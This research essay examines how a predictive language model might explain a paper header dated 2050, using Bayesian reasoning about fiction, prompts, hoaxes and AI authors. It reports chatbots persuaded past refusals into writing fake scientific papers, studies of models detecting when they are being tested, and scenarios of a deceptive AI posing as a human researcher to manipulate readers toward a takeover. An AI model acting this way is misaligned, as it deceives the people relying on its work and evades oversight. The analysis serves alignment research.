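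Chatbots have since made fake papers better and easier to produce. *I asked Claude to write a fake scientific paper* (2026) describes a test from April 2026 by a researcher at the University of Virginia. Claude Opus 4.6 refused a few times, then complied after the researcher persuaded it that the purpose was educational. The paper it wrote claims to use gene activity in single cells to work out how proteins fold, although gene activity reveals almost nothing about folding. Under the sorting rule used here, the paper counts as AI-written, but a skilled human hoaxer would aim for much the same effect.

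The fake could fool a reader who skimmed it. It uses the template of a leading conference, cites 35 real papers, compares its method with eight real methods and includes a theorem with a sketch of a proof. But a reader who checked it would find that the authors' institutions don't exist, the proof skips every important step, the results have no error bars and the link to the code is dead. When the researcher asked the same model to review the paper in a fresh conversation, it scored the paper 2 out of 10 and recommended rejection.

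Users can also persuade other chatbots to help. Scientific American's *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper* covers a test of 13 models by Alexander Alemi, an Anthropic researcher working in a personal capacity, and Paul Ginsparg, the founder of the preprint site arXiv. The requests ranged from naive questions to deliberate fraud. GPT-5 refused or redirected all of them when asked only once. In longer exchanges, with replies as simple as a request for more detail, every model eventually helped with at least some requests. The results have not been peer reviewed, and another language model judged how far each answer helped. Semafor's *AI-generated papers flood submissions to scientific journals* (2026) mentions a researcher who created a fake paper in 54 seconds. A predictor trained on recent text should therefore assign a higher probability to fakes than one trained on text from 2015.

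There are examples of parody papers, but no good estimate of how common they are. Scientists have posted joke papers on arXiv since at least 2002, mostly around 1 April. These are evidently a very small share of arXiv submissions, and Tamminen's date of 14 March makes a joke of this kind somewhat less likely. A joke paper can also contain real work, so valid analysis does not prove that the author was serious. One paper in *April Fools physics papers 2026* (2026) looks for constellations in data from DESI, a project that maps galaxies, and names one of them "The DESI Stick Woman". It then uses the constellations' sizes to test whether matter is spread evenly through the universe, and finds that the results agree with standard cosmology.

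### The Definitive Alignment Textbook

Hubinger and colleagues give an example that is harder to classify than Tamminen's header. A user who wants a solution to the alignment problem might prompt a model with the title "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)". They point out that this would also be a great title for an April Fools' post on LessWrong, a discussion site where many alignment researchers write. Mentioning endorsements may even backfire, because titles this boastful are rare for real textbooks and common for parodies. Fiction becomes especially likely if the model predicts a counterfactual present.

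They propose conditioning on more observations, and also suggest the date and source labels discussed earlier. They expect that enough observations would specify what the user wants, and think the problem is unlikely to be very severe in the long run. For example, the prompt could show that the post was still there on later days and was not published on 1 April. It could also include detailed technical analysis by other people, articles from reliable news sources and cryptographically signed statements in which alignment researchers agree that the solution is valid.

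How much an observation helps depends on which hypothesis it is meant to exclude. A date other than 1 April is weak evidence against parody, since Stern and Grefenstette's joke is dated 31 March. *An unexplained annual spike in false claims on the EA Forum*, which is almost certainly a joke itself, treats the forum's April Fools' posts as a statistical mystery. It makes the fair point that 1 April lasts about 45 hours, counted from its start in New Zealand to its end in Hawaii. Seeing the post on later days is better evidence against a prank, but not against an honest error, because wrong proofs can stay online for years. Technical analysis by others is the best evidence against error, if they actually checked the work.

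Fiction is the hardest to exclude this way, because all of these observations reach the model as text in a prompt. A novelist who can invent a textbook can also invent the reviews. This matters for the arithmetic of combining evidence. Suppose that half of genuine textbooks and 5% of parodies come with a given endorsement. The likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the endorsement is for a genuine textbook than for a parody, is then 10. Five independent endorsements would have a combined ratio of

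$$10^5 = 100{,}000$$

But one author may have made up all five. If 2% of parodies come with the full set, and half of genuine textbooks do, the combined ratio is

$$\frac{0.5}{0.02} = 25$$

More endorsements from the same author would barely raise this number. A very long list might lower it, because it would suggest that somebody had assembled it for a model to read.

Signed statements don't solve this. A novelist can invent a researcher's praise but can't produce a valid signature without that researcher's private key, and neither can the user. The textbook doesn't exist yet, so no honest researcher has signed a statement about it, and the user would have to make up a signature. A model able to verify signatures would recognise it as false and have more reason to suspect fiction or a hoax. A model that can't verify them would have only a string of characters that anyone could have typed.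 The user could add a news report saying that the signatures are valid, but a novelist could write that too.

More observations also mean more chances for a mistake. Hubinger and colleagues imagine conditioning a model on a video that subtly violates the laws of physics. The model might conclude that the video comes from an animated film. A review that praises chapter 12 of a textbook with 11 chapters could have the same effect. As one alternative, they suggest conditioning on a second model's verdict, such as that an image contains a dog, instead of on a particular image. For the textbook, the verdict could be that the document is real research. The first model would then fill in the details, which makes contradictions less likely, but this only works if it has learned to treat such verdicts as reliable.

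Evidence that the model can check is more useful, especially against honest error. In *Conditioning Generative Models*, Jermyn suggests adding 132 theorems to the prompt, together with Alice's proofs of them. A confused Alice might complete one set of tasks by luck, but she is very unlikely to produce 132 correct proofs that way. The proofs support her alignment research only to the extent that being good at proving theorems goes with being good at alignment research. The user also has to supply the proofs, so they are limited to ones humans have already found and can't show that Alice is much better than the best humans. Jermyn's other prompt avoids this limit by stating that Alice has solved 47 open problems, without including her proofs, but then the model has to rely on the checkers' word.

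To get around this, Jermyn proposes that the user first ask Alice for some of those proofs and check them independently. The user can do the same with whatever a model writes under Tamminen's header. A correct proof is valid even if the model was writing a short story. But a proof only covers the formal part of the paper. It could show that some networks satisfy Tamminen's definition of honesty even though the definition fails to capture what people mean by the word, and a sincere author could overlook this.

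Jermyn acknowledges a similar risk for the textbook from the year 4000. If alignment is harder than the prompt assumes, the most probable world that fits the prompt may be one where people are confused. He suggests generating several textbooks from slightly different histories and comparing them. This would probably expose a mistake that occurs in only one textbook, but not one that researchers in all the histories would make.

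## A prompt written to extract an answer

Someone may have typed the Tamminen header to make a language model write the paper. In the thought experiment, this is the correct explanation. A more capable model should work this out more easily, so better models may be more prone to the problems it causes.

Someone writing a prompt addresses it to a model, writes only the opening of the paper and doesn't need anyone to believe it, whereas a hoaxer has to write a whole paper that people will believe. A date of 2050 counts against a hoax, but it is what someone would type to get a model to produce research from 2050.

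The text also breaks off where the useful part would begin, but for a base model this isn't evidence of a prompt. In training, the model predicts each document piece by piece, so at some point it has to continue every journal article from the header alone. Only the content of the header can provide that evidence.

### From an unlikely observation to a prompt

The header could be a live prompt, which a user is giving the model right now, or a recorded prompt, which the camera copied from a chat log or a published collection. The live prompt is the true explanation, but a predictor estimates what its camera would record, and the live prompt is not in the training data. Whether the live-prompt explanation affects the output depends on what the model has learned to predict.

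Hubinger and colleagues explain how a predictor could come to treat an observation as a prompt. Suppose a user conditions it on something very unlikely, such as a full solution to the alignment problem. Either events in the world led to this text, or somebody made it up to extract a prediction about a world where those events happened. The less likely the events are, the less likely it is that they led to the text, but making it up is no harder. A prompt is therefore the better explanation for a sufficiently unlikely observation. The training data probably also contain examples of people prompting models, which makes a prompt more likely still.

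The model's output could be useless if it predicts how a human would extend the prompt. After the Tamminen header, a user might add an abstract, some praise for the paper and an instruction to include every proof. A model that predicted this would write the instruction and might never get to the proofs. Replacing a long prompt with fine-tuning doesn't avoid the problem, because somebody still has to type a question, and the model could predict a longer version of it.

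Base models can write the prompter's part if the prompt's format makes that the likely continuation. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) describes giving base models a chat log that ends with the label for the user's turn, so that they write the user's next message. This result is intended, because the study's aim is to simulate people.

If the model instead treats the header as part of a recorded prompt, it continues with the rest of the record, which usually includes a chatbot's reply. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes a collection of such records, WildChat-4.8M, which has 3.2 million conversations between people and GPT models, 90% of them with GPT-4o or GPT-4.1-mini. A model that treated the header as part of this collection would most likely write the paper that one of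 those two models would have written, even if it could write a much better one.

### Why hiding the prompt is hard

One response is to keep the model from detecting that its input is a prompt. Hubinger and colleagues suggest training a second model to tell real observations from made-up ones, then using only prompts that it classifies as real. This works only if the second model detects prompts as well as the first does. The user can also leave out details that are impossible to fake, such as a complete video frame from the future, and have the model fill them in. Date and source labels might also help, unless the model has learned that labels in prompts can be false.

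The researchers nevertheless think this approach is unlikely to succeed, because some facts are much easier to check than to produce. Their example is RSA-2048, a published 617-digit product of two primes. Anyone with the primes can check them with one multiplication, but nobody is known to have found them.

Suppose somebody will have factored the number by 2050, and a user wants a model to continue a newspaper from that year. The real newspaper could print the factors, but the user doesn't know them. If the user makes them up, the model can multiply them and get a different number. If the user leaves them out, their absence may be suspicious, especially if everything else that is hard to fake is missing too.

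*Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* uses the same number to illustrate a slightly different worry, that a deceptive AI within the model's predicted world could work out that somebody is using the model. Its author considers a prompt that says a character knows the number's factors but doesn't list them. This is plausible text, because people can easily believe such things. But a character who can be fooled about this may also have poor judgement about other matters. The factors are also only one of many possible checks, and a user could not write a special prompt to counter each one.

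The argument is stronger for long prompts. The Tamminen header alone contains nothing that a model could check by calculation, but a user might add reviews, endorsements and proofs to exclude fiction or honest error, and these give the model much more to check.

### Two ways to continue a recognised prompt

Hubinger and colleagues put more hope in a model that recognises the prompt and still continues it usefully. They contrast two generalisations, or rules that a model might learn from its training:

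- Predict what would follow if this text were real. More exactly, predict what the camera would most likely record, given that it had recorded this text.
- Predict what the prompter would write next.

Training on existing text may not distinguish between these rules. An ordinary article has no prompter, and in a recorded chat, what the camera recorded next is what the user or the chatbot wrote next, so both rules can give the same prediction. They give different predictions for a live prompt, whose continuation is not in the training data. Which rule a model learns therefore depends on inductive biases, the tendency of a training method to favour some rules over others that fit the data equally well. Hubinger and colleagues are quite uncertain about these biases but find it at least quite plausible that a model would learn to treat the text as real.

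This answer assumes that the model has learned a specific camera, such as one that scrapes the internet during a certain period. That camera doesn't record live prompts, so the model can set this explanation aside. If the model has instead learned to predict any stream of text that resembles its training data, the user's typing also counts, and the model could reasonably predict the rest of the prompt.

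Even a model that ignores the live prompt may not write a genuine paper. Suppose, for illustration, that it gives a live prompt a weight of 0.9, fiction 0.06, a genuine paper 0.01 and everything else 0.03. If it ignores the live prompt and scales up the other weights to sum to one, fiction has a weight of 0.6 and a genuine paper 0.1, so the model is still six times as likely to write fiction.

A recorded prompt also remains a plausible source for the text, because the training data contains such prompts. Hubinger and colleagues suggest either adding text that makes a collection of prompts an unlikely source or removing prompts from the training data.

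### When the model takes the text for its own

A similar problem arises if the model infers that it wrote the text itself. This could easily happen, because by the second page of Tamminen's paper, almost all of the input is the model's own output.

This would do no harm if the output were indistinguishable from real text. But Hubinger and colleagues think that models will probably be better at recognising their own text than at writing text that passes for real, again because checking is often easier than producing. For example, a model might write a proof of Tamminen's theorem and then detect a gap that a competent author would have fixed. They acknowledge that the opposite may be true for some kinds of problem.

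If the model infers that it is predicting itself, any continuation is a correct prediction. Suppose it gives the word "theorem" a 30% chance of coming next. Since its own output determines what comes next, the word follows 30% of the time, and the prediction is calibrated. A prediction of 80% would have been just as well calibrated, so the model can predict correctly without writing what a researcher would write.

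Ordinary training does not reward a model for exploiting this, because the model's predictions can't change the existing text it is trained to predict. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* summarises a proposal by Johannes Treutlein that relies on this protection. Its drawback is that developers could not use reinforcement learning from human feedback, because that method trains a model on its own output.

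Hubinger and colleagues want a model to predict what would follow if the text were on the internet, whoever wrote it. A model that only extends prompts or predicts itself is of little use, so they expect developers to have to solve both problems for practical reasons.

### Prompts in the training data

The weight of a recorded prompt depends on how common prompts are in the training data. No one seems to have counted prompts directly across a whole corpus, but Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, counted a phrase that chatbots often use, "as an AI language model". It never occurs in the 383 billion tokens of the Pile, a corpus from before chat transcripts were widely available. It occurs about 700 times in the 2.6 trillion tokens of Dolma, a later corpus (0.28 per billion tokens), and about 1,700 times in 0.65 billion tokens of example conversations for fine-tuning (2,664 per billion).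 The count misses any chat without the phrase, but it suggests that general corpora contained little chat text when Dolma was compiled.

Public chats have since become easier to find. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) describes a version of ShareChat that contains 129,584 publicly shared user conversations from April 2023 to October 2025.

Developers also add prompts deliberately, often in mid-training, a stage between the main training and fine-tuning. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, describes a mid-training mix of 100 billion tokens. Of this mix, 6.1% is instruction data (requests and answers), 13.9% is artificial questions and answers, and 8.3% is worked-out reasoning, mostly from other models. The developers still call the result a base model, although its training included billions of tokens of prompts.

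Other recent models have similar proportions. According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), general chat made up about 30% of a 60-billion-token mid-training stage. *dQwen3.5* (2026) describes a training mix in which 12% of tokens came from the code portion of a fine-tuning-style dataset released for pretraining. In *FineInstructions* (2026), the researchers went further and turned ordinary documents into pairs of instructions and answers, producing about 300 billion tokens from one corpus.

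Developers have good reasons not to remove this material. In a test for Olmo 3, a data mix with instructions and reasoning did better on every measure than one without them. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) cites studies in which models needed much less instruction tuning later when about 1% of their training samples were instruction data.

The formatting of this material could also make a prompt harder to tell from an article. When the Olmo 3 developers trained on chats with special markers between the turns, the model started producing the markers itself. Its score on a set of maths problems fell from 49.43 to 0, mainly because the scoring software could no longer find the answers, so the developers replaced the markers with blank lines. In this format, a title followed by a blank line could be either a request or the start of an article.

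Even if prompts become very common, few will begin with a header like the Tamminen one. Suppose that prompts make up 5% of documents and that fiction with such a header occurs once per million documents. One prompt in 50,000 would then have to begin this way for prompts to match fiction as a source of these headers. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the total share of prompts isn't enough to determine how much weight this hypothesis deserves.

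### Recognising artificial inputs

A model's response to a live prompt depends on whether it can recognise that someone wrote the prompt for a purpose. The closest evidence comes from research on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 records of chats and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked 12 models up to five questions about a record, such as whether it seemed to come from a benchmark. Each record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

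They then calculated how often a randomly chosen test scored higher than a randomly chosen record of real use, a measure called AUROC. Random guessing gives 0.5. The 12 models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 was the highest. In each of the three closed-source families, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model did best. This supports the expectation that more capable models are better at finding the true explanation, though part of the signal may come from style. In a separate experiment on real coding sessions, 11.25% of the variation in scores depended on which model had written the replies.

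Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so their results don't show how often models would consider the question on their own, but they also summarise earlier work that does. Claude 3 Opus once remarked during a retrieval task that someone might have inserted a sentence "as a joke or to test if I was paying attention". In some tests for scheming, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned evaluations in up to a third of its runs, while models that don't reason step by step did so less than 1% of the time. A model that doesn't mention being tested may still have noticed the signs. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports internal representations that distinguish tests from real use, although nobody had explicitly trained the models to do this.

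These findings apply only indirectly to the Tamminen header. The tests and the real conversations both contain prompts, so a model that tells them apart is inferring why someone prompted a model, not whether a text is a prompt at all. It also has a whole conversation to judge from, which gives far more clues than the header's four lines.

### Does fine-tuning settle the matter?

Fine-tuning largely stops a model from extending a request instead of answering it. Developers train the model on many examples in which an answer follows a request. Recognising that a text is a prompt then helps the model respond usefully.

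This behaviour may depend on the chat format. Šekrst tested three fine-tuned versions of a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model with and without the markers that show whose turn it is. With the markers, the models referred to themselves as an AI in 31% to 34% of continuations. Without them, they did so in 5% to 7%, compared with 1.8% for the base model. The study looked only at how small models describe themselves, so a large assistant might behave differently. But the result suggests that an assistant given the Tamminen header without the markers might continue it much as a base model would.

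Fine-tuning also seems to build on characters that the base model can already write. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identified a direction in the internal states of fine-tuned models that corresponds to their assistant character. Shifting the base models in that direction tended to make them write as helpful humans, and the association with being an AI seemed to come from later training. This is compatible with the idea that fine-tuning is another way to condition a predictor.

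Even if the assistant always answers, it has to infer what the user wants. The header could be a request for a serious attempt at the theorem, a piece of fiction, or help finding an existing article. Training on people's judgements may not reward the serious attempt, because people who can't check a proof may approve of one that only looks right. If the assistant attempts the theorem, the paper is its own work under an invented name. The user could have left out the header and asked for a sufficient condition for honesty in trained networks.

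## A paper written by an AI

A paper that really comes from 2050 may have no human author, because AIs may do most research by then. A strong paper from before the training cutoff may also have no human author, because AIs now solve some problems that people failed to solve for decades.

The sorting rule counts both as AI-written papers, whether or not the work is sound. The hypothesis therefore predicts less about the continuation than the others do. A chatbot from 2022 would follow the Tamminen header with fluent generalities about honesty. A system that can do research might prove a real theorem, and a deceptive AI might write an argument with a flaw where few readers would check. To predict the next lines, a model has to divide the probability it gives to AI authorship among AIs with different abilities and aims.

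The paper is signed Ruta Tamminen, a human name, which is some evidence against an AI author. If an AI did write it, either a person signed the AI's work or the AI used a false name. Text by AIs posing as humans already exists. Retraction Watch, a website that tracks withdrawn research, mentions a research company that advertised itself as "never AI" and offered the site a guest post. The company turned out to be entirely AI, though people presumably set it up.

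Many papers have mixed human and AI authorship. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's account of ten mathematical results, in which a model found the arguments and people then used the same model to write them up as manuscripts. It makes most sense to sort such papers by who found the result, because that limits what they can contain.

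### The chess example

Hubinger and colleagues imagine conditioning a model on an exceptionally strong game of chess. In 1990, the most likely explanation for such a game was that exceptional humans had played it. By 2022, machines played better than any human, so a sufficiently strong game almost certainly came from a machine, even if the moves were identical to those of a 1990 game.

The same reasoning applies to papers. Let $n$ be the number of papers that AIs or humans write and $s$ the share of them that reach a given standard. For a paper of that standard,

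$$\frac{P(\text{AI author})}{P(\text{human author})} = \frac{n_{\text{AI}} \times s_{\text{AI}}}{n_{\text{human}} \times s_{\text{human}}}$$

Suppose humans write 900,000 papers, of which nine are exceptional, and AIs write 100,000, of which none are. Any exceptional paper then has a human author. If AIs improve until one in 1,000 of their papers is exceptional, they write 100 of them, so an exceptional paper is about 11 times as likely to be by an AI as by a human. AIs still write only a tenth of all papers, so an ordinary paper remains about nine times as likely to be by a human.

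Hubinger and colleagues expect both quantities to rise for AIs. More AIs will write for the internet, so any given text will be more likely to have an AI author. AIs will also improve, which will raise that likelihood further for good texts. The Tamminen header contains no research, so at first only the number of AI-written papers with such headers matters. The quality of those papers matters once the text contains something a reader can check.

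### The "AI writer" sample

In another example, Hubinger and colleagues gave a version of GPT-3.5 the heading "The future of AI" and had it pick the most probable next word each time. It wrote a bland article about job losses and the misuse of AI, and ended by crediting it to "an AI writer". They concluded that by this point the model probably treated an AI author as more likely than not.

They caution that the model was fine-tuned, so its training may have biased it towards describing itself as an AI. They got the same text again that day but a different one when they tried later. When they placed the words "This article was written by" directly under the heading, before any article, the model continued with "[Sophia]". This suggests that it did not just expect most such articles to be by AIs. It may instead have recognised its own prose as typical of an AI, or learned that only AI-written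 articles end with a line like this. Sophia is also the name of a humanoid robot, so "[Sophia]" may not refer to a human.

The sample is even weaker evidence because it was generated by always picking the most probable word. The probability of a human author is split among thousands of possible names, so the closing line could credit "an AI writer" even if the model assigned a much higher total probability to human authors. Many random samples of the closing line would have been better evidence.

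### How much AIs write now

Developers deliberately add some AI-written text to training data, such as the artificial questions and worked-out reasoning in recent mid-training mixes, and they collect more when they scrape the internet. The scraped AI text is hard to count because a fluent text under a human name may show no sign that an AI wrote it.

Invented references are an indirect sign of AI writing, since chatbots often produce them. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* summarises an audit of nearly 2.5 million papers in PubMed, an index of biomedical research. One in 2,828 papers from 2023 cited a paper that doesn't exist. The rate rose most sharply in mid-2024, reaching one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

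These figures show rapid growth, though even the latest rate is below 0.4%. They don't measure how many papers AIs write. A person may have written a counted paper and used a chatbot only for its bibliography, and an AI-written paper with real references, like Claude's fake protein paper, would not be counted.

### AI authors in mathematics

In mathematics, AIs went from finding old proofs to writing new ones in about a year. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had only found published solutions that the problem list's maintainer didn't know about. In February 2026, OpenAI attempted ten research-level problems from the First Proof challenge. After hearing from experts, it considered at least five of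 its proofs likely to be correct and was no longer confident in another, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, most of them written by an unreleased model. The average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* cites a report that nearly all the results came from a single AI agent answering a single prompt. The manuscripts are therefore clearer examples of AI authorship than the ten earlier ones. Exceptions include a paper on the Riemann zeta function that people edited for readability.

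*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. About 42% of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

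OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, because two of the papers relied on a construction in the third. OpenAI also revised 14 others. In Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, says he expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but also some errors, possibly serious ones.

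Readability is a separate problem. Another mathematician told Scientific American that he would probably have deleted some of the papers if a stranger had emailed them to him. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a colleague who could not follow the paper on one of his favourite problems. A model that inferred this kind of author for the Tamminen header might write a correct proof that nobody could use without a lot more work.

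In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians ran several proof checkers on the code and that the checkers accepted every step.

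Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI separately published proofs that VP does not equal VNP. This algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem had been open since 1979. A research version of Claude found Anthropic's proof, wrote the paper and produced the Lean code, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків*. Anthropic acknowledged that no human mathematician had checked the proof. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) adds that three independently developed checkers had accepted it.

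A computer check of a proof's code doesn't establish that the code proves what the paper claims. The Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports a mismatch in OpenAI's September proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team found that the proof's Lean code didn't correspond to the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI suggests its models may have found two different proofs.

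A formal proof can also establish less than a company claims. OpenAI announced in October that it had proved the existence part of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns whether a theory underlying particle physics is mathematically sound. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a post on a Columbia University blog, disputes this because the official statement of the problem does not accept the weak kind of existence that OpenAI proved unless the proof also establishes further properties of the theory.

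### What this does to the prior

The effect of these results on a predictor depends on its training cutoff. Tim Santens, a mathematician who contributed to Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), writes that he had considered one of OpenAI's October results "complete science fiction". A model trained on text up to 2024 would probably have assigned such a result a low probability and treated a paper claiming it as fiction or an honest error. For a model trained on text up to the end of 2026, AI authorship is a third explanation that fits well.

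Humans still work at the highest level of mathematics, however. Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a rival 900-page draft proof of the Riemann Hypothesis without AI assistance, and had shown it to colleagues months before Alpöge's announcement. Mathematicians are still checking it. If it is correct, then even a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis would be weaker evidence of an AI author than a very strong game of chess is of a machine player.

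A predictor trained on the papers published so far may also overestimate how often an AI that attempts a hard theorem succeeds, because those papers mostly record successes. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, and the claimed full solutions amount to about 6% of them. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also release the problems that the model failed to solve.

The evidence also comes almost entirely from mathematics, where computers can check the answers. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that this ability doesn't extend far beyond abstract subjects like mathematics and coding. So an AI that can prove Tamminen's theorem might still choose a poor definition of honesty.

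These results weaken the earlier doubt that a model trained on existing text could write a paper with new results. Roman Sauer, another contributor to *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions*, recognised a favourite technique of his in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. The model had produced new mathematics by using a known method in unexpected places. But it reached its results by long reasoning, and a base model that writes one word after another may not be able to do the same.

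### A future AI under a human name

The researcher who doubted that prompts could reach other worlds had a further objection to asking for a post from 2050. It goes as follows:

1. The user wants research that doesn't exist yet, so the model is useful only if it can extrapolate far beyond its training data.
2. A model that extrapolates well also forecasts the development of AI, and it may conclude that an AI will have taken over the world before 2050.
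3. Text from 2050 under a human researcher's name would then be the work of that AI, posing as the researcher.
4. The AI would write it to influence readers in ways that help bring about its takeover.

If this is right, the model has to extrapolate well enough to do new research but not so well that it predicts the takeover. Nobody knows whether the range between those two levels of ability is wide enough to be useful. Hubinger and colleagues similarly conclude that predicting the future in general is safe only if misaligned AIs were already unlikely to exist, so by itself it does little to improve humanity's chances.

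The third premise is the weakest, because a takeover doesn't guarantee that anyone will publish alignment papers afterwards. Let $T$ be the model's probability of a takeover before 2050, $a$ the rate at which the AI would then release papers with such a header, and $g$ the rate at which humans would release them if there were no takeover. Ignoring other AI authors,

$$\frac{P(\text{AI posing as a human} \mid \text{header})}{P(\text{human author} \mid \text{header})} = \frac{T \times a}{(1-T) \times g}$$

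Suppose the model assigns a 1 in 32 chance to humanity avoiding an AI takeover. If the AI released such papers as often as humans would have, the odds would be 31 to 1 that the AI wrote this one. If it released them a hundredth as often, a human author would be about three times as likely as the AI. If it released none, the header would prove that no takeover had happened. A model can therefore assign a high probability to a takeover and still infer a human author.

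An AI that had already taken over would have little reason to deceive the readers of 2050, so the fourth premise only makes sense if the paper's intended readers are people in the past who consult a predictor. Hubinger and colleagues point out that the AI could easily reach them by publishing alignment work that would manipulate people if an earlier model predicted it and showed it to them. It is less clear what the AI would gain, since its own past is already settled. They accept that many such AIs might not care, but think the danger exists as long as some would and the model's predictions reflect this.

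The argument also depends on the model's forecasts, so a user's belief that a takeover is unlikely offers no protection if the model predicts otherwise. Hubinger and colleagues give a similar example, in which a user conditions on a nuclear war that would slow AI development. If the model predicts that such a war is extremely unlikely, it may assign a higher probability to manipulation by an AI as the explanation for the reports of war. They think developers could avoid this mistake when predicting the future by first measuring the probabilities that the model assigns to such events. This would be much harder for counterfactual presents.

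A model might also have no real forecast for 2050. If it keeps writing as if it were still in the period of its training data, as many models did in the tests of verb tense, it has no reason to infer that a future AI wrote the paper. If it does condition on the date, the low probability that data collection continued until 2050 doesn't make an AI author less likely relative to a human one, because it affects the human paper and the AI's imitation equally.

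A date closer to the present should be safer. If the model assigns a 5% chance to a takeover each year, the probability that one has happened is 23% after five years and 71% after 24. But a paper from five years ahead contains much less new research than one from 24 years ahead.

### Honest and deceptive AI authors

If an AI in 2050 does honest and competent research, its paper may be as useful as a human's, and a user might prefer it. Hubinger and colleagues still regard AI authors as a much greater risk than human ones. They expect even unusual human writing to be fairly safe, but see no reason to expect this of everything AIs might write.

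A model can infer a deceptive AI author without having seen one. People can imagine a powerful AI that hides its aims, and a model trained on their writing can include that possibility. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect models to start predicting such AIs before any exist. The model does not have to be as capable as the author it imitates. They compare it to a human researcher trying as hard as possible to write what a hostile superintelligence would write. Trusting that person's advice would be unwise, even though the person has only human abilities. But a weaker model would presumably also be worse at making its deception convincing, so the danger should depend partly on the model's own skill.

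Honest and deceptive papers would look much the same at first. Each would define its terms, cite earlier work and state its assumptions. An honest AI's mistakes could occur anywhere, while a deceptive AI would put the flaw where readers were least likely to find it. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that users could solve this by demanding a proof that a computer can check, because people can't formally verify most of what they want from an AI and the checking itself may have weaknesses. In the disputes over Navier–Stokes and Yang–Mills, outsiders found a gap between a formal proof and the claims that accompanied it. A deceptive author could create such a gap on purpose.

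Another option is to make an honest AI author more likely. The prompt could include news reports that all the major laboratories had adopted a particular method of building safe AI. If the model assigns some probability to the method working, reports of success make an aligned author more probable. If it assigns none, the same reports suggest that the people involved were mistaken or manipulated. The user also needs a good idea of which method to name, and could then try using that method directly. Hubinger and colleagues consider this approach more useful as a backup, in case an attempt to exclude AI authors fails. No such attempt can rule them out completely, because a capable AI might already exist and be able to fake whatever the prompt contains.

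Developers could also remove AI-written text from the training data, so that the model learns that its data never includes any. If some gets through, the model can no longer learn that rule. This could easily happen. For example, a filter that trusted authors' descriptions of themselves would have kept the "never AI" company's text. Developers could avoid having to detect AI-written text by training only on text from before AIs wrote much, but they would lose all the research since then.

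Even a perfect filter might not be enough. A powerful AI could persuade people to write what it wanted, and their text would pass through the filter because humans had written it.

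## How the ranking changes as the paper becomes more impressive

A paper can impress readers with claims about its own importance, such as a title announcing the solution to a famous problem, or with things they can check, such as a valid proof. Anyone can make such claims. Jermyn's prompts in *Conditioning Generative Models* include both a claim that Alice has solved 47 open problems and the full text of her 132 proofs, which shows her ability.

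A proof counts as shown quality only if the predictor can follow it. Otherwise, the predictor can't distinguish the proof from symbols that merely look convincing, and can treat it only as a claim of quality.

### Three versions of the paper

Suppose a predictor has read only enough of the header to infer that the text is a research paper dated 2050. The first column of numbers below gives the weight of each hypothesis about the text's origin at this point. The other columns give likelihoods, the probabilities that a text of each origin would have a certain feature. All the numbers are illustrative.

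| Origin hypothesis | Prior, given the date | Modest title | Famous claim | Checkable result, given the famous claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.000000001 |
| Prompt | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.000001 |
| Hoax or parody | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.000000001 |
| Honest error | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.000000001 |
| Genuine human paper | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| AI-written paper | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.9 |

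The modest title is Tamminen's own, "A Sufficient Condition for Honesty in Trained Networks". Half of genuine papers have a title this modest, but only 5% of papers in stories do, because a story about a paper usually needs the paper to be important.

In the famous claim, her title becomes "A Proof That P Does Not Equal NP". Storytellers, hoaxers and people writing prompts can claim whatever they like. Famous problems also attract honest mistakes, as the many failed attempts at this one suggest. Only one genuine human paper in a thousand solves such a problem.

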